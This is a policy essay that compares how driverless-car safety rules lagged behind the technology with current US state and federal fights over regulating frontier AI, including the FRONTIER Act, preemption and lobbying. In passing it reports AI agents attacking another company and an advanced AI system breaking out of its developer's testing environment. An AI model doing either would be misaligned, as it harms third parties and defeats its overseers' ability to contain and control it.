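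San Francisco thought the permits had come too early. The commission had authorized both Cruise and Waymo to operate driverless cars in the city that August, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The city had asked it to require that the cars meet safety standards first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). That requirement might have slowed Cruise's expansion, but it probably would not have prevented this crash. Cars should normally pull over after a collision, and few testers would have thought to try this with a person underneath the car. Cruise is therefore a weak example of a safety rule that came too late, and the crash-reporting rule it broke had been in force for more than two years.

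### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued that rule, its Standing General Order, on June 29, 2021. The order requires named carmakers and robotaxi companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before impact. The federal vehicle safety act already allowed NHTSA to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions," so the agency did not need a new law. It did not use that power for this purpose until more than three years after Herzberg's death.

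Before the order, NHTSA had no routine way to learn whether software had been driving when a car crashed. It could draw on news stories, owner complaints and manufacturers' defect reports. California required companies testing there to report their crashes, while Arizona treated a test car with a driver much like any other car. In 2018, nobody could have given a national count of crashes involving automated systems.

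NHTSA published its first figures in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems in use, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 crashes involving more highly automated vehicles. Most of these crashes therefore involved cars that ordinary people were supposed to be supervising. The figures could not show that Teslas were more dangerous than other brands, because there were many Teslas on the road and Tesla can use its cars' data connections to detect crashes that other makers may never hear about. Some companies had also confused the two categories in their reports, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the errors.

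NHTSA says the Level 2 reports filed under the order have informed numerous investigations. In the Cruise case, a false report filed under the order gave prosecutors a specific document to cite. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it had to add details to four others.

NHTSA has amended its Standing General Order on crash reporting several times. In 2023 it added a five-day deadline for reporting some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). After the change of administration in 2025, NHTSA kept the order but eased its reporting requirements, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, though some people had expected a repeal.

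NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June, gives companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one. A crash is serious if someone is killed or taken to a hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For automated driving systems, a crash that requires a tow also counts. Companies report lesser crashes of vehicles with these systems monthly, but usually need not report one that causes $1,000 or less in damage if another vehicle hit theirs. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

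Five days is still fast enough to warn NHTSA of a defect, and dropping duplicate reports probably does the public no harm. A bigger problem is that the order has only ever covered crashes, which it defines as physical impacts. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anything, its operator doesn't have to report it under the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies.

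The order also does not make companies report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. NHTSA calls it an early-warning tool and says it was not built for comparisons that adjust for distance and similar differences. Yet NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its mileage, including miles driven in each zip code, along with software updates and known traffic violations.

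Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential, but the requirement still rests on an order that a future administrator could withdraw. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, NHTSA had intended to propose a permanent rule before the earlier version of the order expired in April 2026. In May 2026, the agency was still planning to propose one.

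### Rules for how the cars drive

Until 2026 NHTSA had barely started on standards for how automated vehicles drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described its plan to write them in a Bloomberg interview that appears in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies," the things an automated vehicle must be able to do. It will then design tests for them. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

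That schedule looks tight, because the research project that NHTSA announced two weeks later would run until about the summer of 2029 if it takes the full three years. The agency would then have to write the standards before it had all the data, or miss the deadline.

The tests will also be hard to design. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a standard has to be precise enough for a company to know whether its cars pass. A test can check whether a car stops for a school bus on a track, but a car that passes may still fail at dusk, with the bus half hidden behind a truck. Companies may also tune their software to the published tests. A standard would still set a minimum, and Waymo's recent failures suggest what it should cover. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and earlier in 2026 the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through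 construction zones at speed.

Under rules California adopted on April 28, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation can send the company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance." It had been unclear since 2012 who would get the ticket, and the rules came nearly four years after Cruise began charging for driverless rides. The California DMV's announcement attaches no fine to the notice, so its effect depends on whether the department uses the record to restrict a company.

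The rules also deal with the problem that San Francisco's firefighters had reported by August 2023. Emergency officials can draw an electronic boundary around an incident, and companies must direct their cars out within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather, so it has more choices short of a full suspension. Some of these provisions take effect in stages.

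On November 11, 2026, California applied a limit of that kind to Waymo, barring its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. The state acted quickly and narrowly, without waiting for someone to be hurt. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so the federal crash-reporting order probably did not require a report. The incident also shows a weakness of recalls. Waymo had already recalled cars over construction zones and reopened its freeway service in July, and four months later its cars drove into another construction zone. The causes may have differed, but no rule required an independent test of the repair before the cars returned to freeways.

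### How safe the cars are

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which is the best argument against treating any of this as an emergency. It calculates its own rate by dividing the crashes it reports to NHTSA by the miles it has driven. It compares that with a human rate for the areas where it operates, based on police crash records and traffic estimates. It adjusts the human rate for the streets its cars use and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

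The method has several limits, and they do not all favor Waymo:

- Waymo counts crashes that other drivers caused, such as a car running into the back of a robotaxi. This makes its cars look worse than a count of its own mistakes would.
- The human rate is an estimate, and the correction for unreported crashes raises it. If the correction is too large, Waymo's advantage is smaller than 82%.
- The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. This is appropriate for asking whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a sober, careful driver would be a harder test, and that is the standard Britain has chosen.
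- The figure leaves out harms that are not crashes, such as delaying an ambulance.
- It describes past driving, mostly on city streets, and says little about freeways, snow or the next city.

Even if Waymo had overestimated human drivers' injury crash rate by half, its cars would still have about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They have not yet driven enough miles to show the same for deaths.

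But the figure covers only Waymo, and nobody has shown anything similar for most of its competitors. A safety rule matters most for the least careful company on the road, which in 2018 was Uber. Rules written around Waymo's record would not have protected Herzberg from Uber's car.

### Missing law, unused powers or missing information

Protection came late for different reasons in different cases.

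| Problem | Early sign | Response | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked that safety drivers watched the road | Herzberg's death, March 2018 | Pennsylvania's guidance in July 2018, and no change in Arizona by November 2019 | Use of existing powers |
| No national record of crashes | The same crash | Federal order, June 2021 | Use of existing powers |
| A robotaxi company hid part of a crash | October 2023 | California suspended its permits in 22 days | Information |
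| Police could not cite a driverless car's operator | A legislative analyst's question, April 2012 | California's rules, April 2026 | Law |
| Robotaxis got in the way of fire crews | San Francisco's complaints by August 2023 | California's rules, April 2026 | Law |
| No federal standard for driving | Driverless rides open to the public, October 2020 | NHTSA hopes to finish by January 2029 | An accepted way to test driving |

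The delays over tickets and emergency scenes came from gaps in the law. California needed a new statute to let officials order cars out of an area. But Herzberg's death, the most serious harm in the table, happened in a state whose governor could regulate testing by executive order and had done so 17 days earlier. NHTSA could have required crash reports in 2018, and safety self-assessments as well. It was just as slow to use its power over the standards that kept Cruise's Origin out of service.

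Officials can fairly say they did not know enough to set a driving standard, which engineers still do not know how to write. That does not excuse the lack of reporting, because agencies require reports to find out what they do not know. Without a new law, NHTSA could now require every robotaxi company to report the miles, software changes and traffic violations that it made Cruise report.

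## How the same arguments appear in AI lobbying

In the Washington Examiner, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer used the history of the 2017 driverless car bills to warn Congress about AI. They repeat two arguments from the debate on cars, that a patchwork of state laws is a problem and that delay does harm. Politicians, companies and campaigners make both arguments about AI, and add that the technology changes too fast for the law to keep up. Some AI companies have also asked governments to regulate them, as Google did in Nevada with self-driving cars.

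Much of the resulting fight is about frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which a few companies build at great expense. The main question is whether Congress should stop the states from regulating these models.

### The driverless car story as a warning about AI

Frazier and Thierer think legislators are repeating the mistake of 2017 by treating the status quo as the safe choice. They count more than 1,500 AI proposals pending in 2026, on subjects from chatbots and biased algorithms to "robot taxes." They write that many deal with conduct that is already illegal and that many more have little or no evidence behind them. In their view, nobody counts the loss to people who go without tools that might have helped them.

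They compare the states' lawmaking on AI to the period under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, when states put up barriers to one another's trade. They say an eighteenth-century rule about which farmer could sell which goods had no national consequences. But a modest state rule on AI, they argue, can change how a company develops a system that people use everywhere, so one state's legislators help decide what the rest of the country gets.

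They also point to China, which they say caught up in electric and driverless cars by treating them as a strategic industry. China allows local experiments that do not conflict with national policy. They fear America could lose its lead in AI while its companies deal with dozens of legal regimes.

They propose that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, meaning training, evaluating and launching leading models. Congress would also encourage state laws that support the national effort, such as AI literacy programs and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules.

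The count of 1,500 bills overstates the burden on companies, because most never become law. Frazier and Thierer want a national framework, but they propose no federal safety duties for AI developers to replace the state rules they would remove. Even the 2017 House bill on driverless cars included some federal duties in return for preemption.

### The patchwork and the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a larger legislative package. The lawyer Charlie Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have preempted all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing." State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

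President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A draft of his executive order called the patchwork of state laws "cumbersome" and cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. He signed the final order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

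An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed no general AI law that a state law could conflict with. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

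The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has told the president and the FTC that they lack the power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts at preemption in the past year was a statute.

States kept legislating. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within ten days of Trump's order, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three laws require large frontier developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

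These laws are a poor example of a patchwork. Bullock finds their transparency requirements substantially identical, so a company can write one framework for all three states. But California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). A company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point, much as a robotaxi company that meets California's insurance requirement has more than enough coverage for Arizona.

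The patchwork of state laws is more likely to be a problem for laws on using AI, for example in hiring or lending, because a business may have to give different notices and keep different records in each state. Yet the main bipartisan proposal in Congress would have left those laws alone and preempted state laws on developing AI, which mostly agree. Its supporters can reply that the next state law may be very different, and that a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

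### Three years of preemption

That proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wanted more oversight, and she has written that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to act.

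The House draft bill would have imposed federal duties in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Large developers would have had to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft also gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year until 2029. The center would have overseen independent companies that audit the developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that it could not have vetoed a model's release.

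Besides the frontier laws, the draft would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office described the frontier laws as "federalized." State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal version.

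AI safety groups attacked the preemption clause at once. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock made a similar objection, though he thought the federal duties were the best anyone had yet proposed, and better than the state versions, because a federal department could write detailed rules and keep them current. He still judged the draft harmful overall. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody could predict how broadly courts would read it, and a state could have lost laws that the draft did not replace. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, which displaces a state's rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where federal rules on the same subjects take over.

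Obernolte and Trahan largely adopted that approach. After seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | What Congress would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce laws aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | Essentially nothing |
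| Draft by Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting | The same kinds of duties, with faster incident reports, and emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model |
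| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | A national minimum |

Trahan's latest outline describes "floor preemption," under which states may be stricter than federal law but not more lenient. The federal minimum wage works this way, whereas federal vehicle standards also rule out stricter state rules. A floor would protect the strictest state laws, but it would not give companies the single national rule they say they need. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, which is difficult when, for example, the state has a shorter reporting deadline but smaller fines.

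The FRONTIER Act has not advanced since its introduction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also handles the bill on driverless cars. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for urgent action on AI after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs.

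Like the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January, when Democrats take control of the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation and the president to be ready to veto it. Londono hopes this will produce a light federal law, but it could as easily produce no law, in which case the states' rules will stand unless courts strike them down.

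### Speed as a reason for fewer rules

Governor Gavin Newsom of California made the clearest official use of the speed argument against an AI law when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill, which was stricter than the one he signed a year later, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. OpenAI, Meta and several investors had lobbied against the bill, mostly on other grounds, such as the risk to innovation.

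His objection applies equally to later legislation. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and so does the FRONTIER Act. A legislature that sets such a threshold is guessing how much computing a dangerous model will need, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less.

The FRONTIER Act deals with only half of this problem. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by rule, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The official could then exempt ordinary companies if they began training models of that size. But covering a dangerous model built with less computing would require lowering the threshold, and the summary mentions only a power to raise it.

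An outline on Sen. Marsha Blackburn's website suggests another way to keep a statute current. The White House science office would review the statute's section on catastrophic risk every year and recommend changes. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the Senate effort to strike the moratorium in 2025. Her outline would still preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it would also add federal duties.

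The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the largest example of a law that came before the means to apply it. Its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin on August 2, 2026. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies did not finish them in time. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November.

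The resulting amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and duties for AI built into products such as machinery by a year, to August 2, 2028.

The Commission's problem resembles the one that made California miss its 2015 deadline for rules on driverless cars. In both cases legislators set a date and left experts to work out how to measure safety, and the experts needed longer. Civil society groups opposed the European delay as deregulation for industry's benefit. They had reason to complain, because people rejected by a flawed hiring system will wait 16 more months for the Act's protection, whether or not anyone was at fault for the missing standards.

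### Speed as a reason for more rules

Other people start from the same belief and want stricter law. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signers wrote that developers were racing one another to build systems that even they could not understand or reliably control.

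The signers wanted the pause to allow time for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large amounts of computing power, outside audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They also thought that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the risks were manageable. Frazier and Thierer want the opposite burden of proof, with the government waiting for real-world evidence of harm before regulating.

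Some of the program has since become law. Illinois will require audits, and all three states require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. It is hard to credit the letter for this, because its signers were one group among many asking for such rules. The schedule was also unrealistic. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just to write three sets of detailed rules after Congress passed the statute, and California's DMV took more than five years to write rules for cars without drivers.

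Bullock's essay makes a more modest argument for haste. He thinks the federal government may need to regulate dangerous AI systems within ten years, and possibly within two. Agencies cannot hire experts and learn to write technical rules in a few months, so he argues that Congress should create the agency before it knows exactly what the agency will have to do. This is a good answer to the complaint that early rules are written without enough knowledge, because an agency can usefully collect reports and train its staff before anyone knows what the final safety standard should be. NHTSA would have been better prepared for the death of Elaine Herzberg if it had begun collecting crash reports before 2018.

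Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited the speed of technological change to defend states' power to regulate. He told Roll Call that the June draft would keep state lawmakers from dealing with new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology." He argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued for a federal law by pointing to how fast AI is developing. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress must make sure regulation "keeps pace without undermining American innovation." Cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us."

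The premise that technology moves fast therefore gives little support to any particular policy. Newsom used it to justify vetoing a law, Carson to defend state laws, Peters to argue for replacing them with a federal one, and the signers of the 2023 letter to argue for stopping the technology. Each also needed an assumption about which institution would respond best, and these assumptions are easier to check than the claim about speed. Carson's is the best supported, since three states have passed frontier laws and Congress has passed none. Bullock is also right that federal agencies have far more expertise than state ones, but that does not show that Congress will use them. Sheila Jasanoff's complaint about the law-lag narrative also applies, because members of Congress who say that technology is outrunning the law are among the few people who can change the law.

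### The cost of delay

Frazier and Thierer apply their "invisible graveyard" to AI in general terms. They write that state rules could delay tools for "some of the most vexing problems facing society," but name no particular tool, disease or number of people. Vice President JD Vance similarly warned at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The argument about delay is serious when a specific product works and is waiting for approval, such as a cancer screening system. It is weaker against the state laws the preemption bills targeted, because California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to write and publish documents and report incidents, but don't make them wait for permission before releasing a model.

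Supporters of regulation warn instead about the risks of delaying it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) quotes the September letter in which the ten House members called recent AI incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur." When the FRONTIER Act came out in July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She did not want such incidents kept secret.

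A lack of rules can also hurt companies. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used its power over exports to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely. A security vulnerability had apparently surprised the administration, which used a law not designed for AI models and gave Anthropic no hearing first.

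The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. California's DMV used a comparable suspension power against Cruise.

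A company might well prefer this procedure to another surprise like the one in June. An AI law can therefore protect a product from arbitrary government action as well as protecting the public. Opponents of regulation who point to the harm from delays seldom consider the harm that arbitrary action can cause.

### Companies that ask for regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful models, and suggested a new agency to license the most capable ones. The following month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

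Altman's changes of position are a reason to judge companies by what they say about particular bills. A general request for regulation commits a company to nothing, and it may win the company a say when officials start drafting. His changes of position do not prove that he was insincere in 2023, since he had proposed licensing only for AI systems above a high threshold of ability.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It already published the kind of safety frameworks the law requires, so compliance took little new work, while competitors that published less had more to do. Trump's draft order described state AI laws as "fear-based regulatory capture." The term normally means that an industry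 controls its regulator, but here the accusation was that safety-minded companies use fear to get rules that hurt their rivals.

One way to test the accusation is to look at who has to comply. The 10,000-mile requirement in an early draft of California's law on self-driving cars would have fallen hardest on newcomers, whereas the FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on the biggest companies:

- A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model and report serious incidents.
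- With revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, it must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the government.
- With revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, it must also pay for an independent organization to assess its safety measures continuously.

Under the bill, a start-up competing with Anthropic or OpenAI would carry a lighter burden than they do until it had spent a billion dollars, so the bill does little to keep small rivals out. Large companies might still gain if one weaker federal law replaced several state laws, as many critics suspected of the June draft. The later bill does not look weaker. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors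 also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, the same as New York's.

A company can also comply with a law without telling the public much. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which meets California's requirement with a brief, general framework even though Musk often warns that AI could destroy humanity. He sees a similar weakness in the Illinois audits, where the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A company that helps write a law may care as much about how vague the wording is as about which duties the law contains.

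### What the money can and cannot explain

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosure filings. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that total also covers lobbying on children's safety, privacy and many other subjects. Companies report which subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so these totals don't show how much went to lobbying on AI.

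Campaign money has grown faster. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million. The network supports candidates who favor light national rules and oppose a patchwork of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group Carson helped found that supports AI safeguards. In June, Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

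Money flows to both sides, though far more of it to the opponents of state regulation, and the outcomes do not simply follow it.

| Decision | Who wanted it | Other reasons it may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoed SB 1047, September 2024 | OpenAI, Meta and investors | The threshold might have missed dangerous smaller models |
| The Senate struck the moratorium, July 2025 | State officials, consumer groups | It offered almost nothing in place of the state laws |
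| California enacted SB 53, September 2025 | Anthropic, safety groups | It was much lighter than the bill Newsom had vetoed |
| Colorado replaced its AI Act, May 2026 | xAI, the Justice Department | The governor had doubted the law since he signed it |
| Obernolte and Trahan narrowed preemption, July 2026 | Safety and consumer groups | AI incidents in June and July made a safety bill more urgent |
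| The EU postponed its high-risk duties, July 2026 | Large European companies | The technical standards were not ready |

The Senate's vote on the moratorium is the best evidence that money is not enough to win federal preemption. Technology companies and their investors wanted it and lost by 98 votes. The vote does not show that the patchwork argument was unsound, because senators may have objected to the ten-year term, the lack of a federal replacement or the intrusion on their own states.

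Colorado comes closest to a victory for opponents of state regulation, but it is also the hardest case to explain. Its 2024 act, the broadest in the country, required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, warning that a patchwork of state laws could hurt innovation. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before Trump signed his order. Then xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

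The lawsuits may have frightened legislators, or given those who already disliked the law a reason to rewrite it. Companies had also complained about its cost, and some of their complaints may have been right. The lawsuits show that a suit can have an effect without a ruling, but because no court decided the case, we don't know whether the federal government could have forced Colorado to change its law.

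Drafts are better evidence of influence than spending totals or votes, because readers can check whether a change a company requested appears in the next version. Such comparisons show that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act moved toward Bullock's one-to-one preemption and Public Knowledge's position, and that much of the federal text began as California's. The sponsors' reasons remain unclear, since they may have found the critics persuasive, needed their votes or always planned to give way on that clause.

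## How far the lesson from cars carries over to AI

Like Frazier and Thierer, Kris Hartley treats driverless cars as a guide to AI policy. His *Policymakers tread the swirling waters of AI innovation* presents Arizona's experience with the cars as a test case for governments facing any fast-changing technology. Hartley, who teaches at Arizona State University, describes the state's method as light-touch and reactive: "act only when problems arise." Among his reservations is that short trials reveal little about long-term effects. But he does not mention the worst problem that arose, the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

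A government can work this way only if it hears about the problems. Arizona's governor could suspend Uber's tests eight days after the crash because police had gone to the scene and the crash was national news. Governments often don't learn of a problem with an AI system until the developer tells them.

### Permission, visibility and place

A driverless car must be legal on public roads, even if only because no law prohibits it. In most countries, a company can release a general AI model, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject, without asking for permission. The main exception is China, which requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public.

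Delays in getting permission are therefore rarely a problem for general models, but they become one when an AI does work that the law reserves for licensed people. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as two examples of protecting existing arrangements at the expense of progress.

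A serious car crash leaves a wreck, witnesses and a police report, and federal rules require robotaxi companies to report it. When Cruise failed to mention that its car had dragged a woman, California's DMV learned of it from another agency. An AI failure may leave a trace only in the developer's logs. Some effects of AI on work are just as hard to see. Liu points out that employment statistics record whether a worker has a job, but generally not whether a machine has taken over some of the worker's tasks.

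A car is also in one place at a time. California could bar Waymo from its freeways without affecting the law in Arizona, but a state that changes how a company develops a model changes the model for users everywhere. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, much as Waymo can update its fleet. It can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because other people then have copies.

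### Forecasts that came true early

For most of the 2010s, "the technology is not ready" was a good answer to companies that blamed the law for keeping driverless cars off the road, because they were years behind their own forecasts. AI, however, has often advanced faster than forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025 (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote that forecasts only a month old already felt much too conservative.

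Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected AI to score around 90% in 2025 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score was about 80%. But the car companies' forecasts were much further off, and AI companies and their critics can no longer assume that lawmakers have years to spare.

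### Chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing a permit, so comparing dates can only test whether protections came late. The dates are clear for companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners.

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, which made the danger widely known. In January 2026, 22 months after his death and 14 months after the lawsuit, California began requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, though nobody can say whether this would have saved him.

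Fourteen months is quick by the standards of vehicle safety, since NHTSA took more than three years after Herzberg's death just to require crash reports. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor write that some harms of chatbots, such as "AI psychosis," surprised most observers. They had discussed chatbots and mental health in an earlier book, but they say that predicting the specific harms and how to avoid them is much harder. They also write that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected, has not materialized. A legislature that tried to act before anyone died, using the forecasts of 2022, might have prepared for the wrong danger, like the royal commission that worried about dust from motor cars.

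This supports Dickinson's warning about early statutes, but only for detailed ones. Lawmakers could have imposed a duty to report serious harm to users without guessing what the harm would be.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Medicine is closer to driving, because the law normally requires a licensed person to write a prescription. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state reduces supervision in stages (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

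| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterward |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, so the state moved from letting AI repeat a doctor's decision to letting it make a new one. The plan resembles California's staged permits for driverless cars and the regulatory sandboxes that Frazier and Thierer want states to offer.

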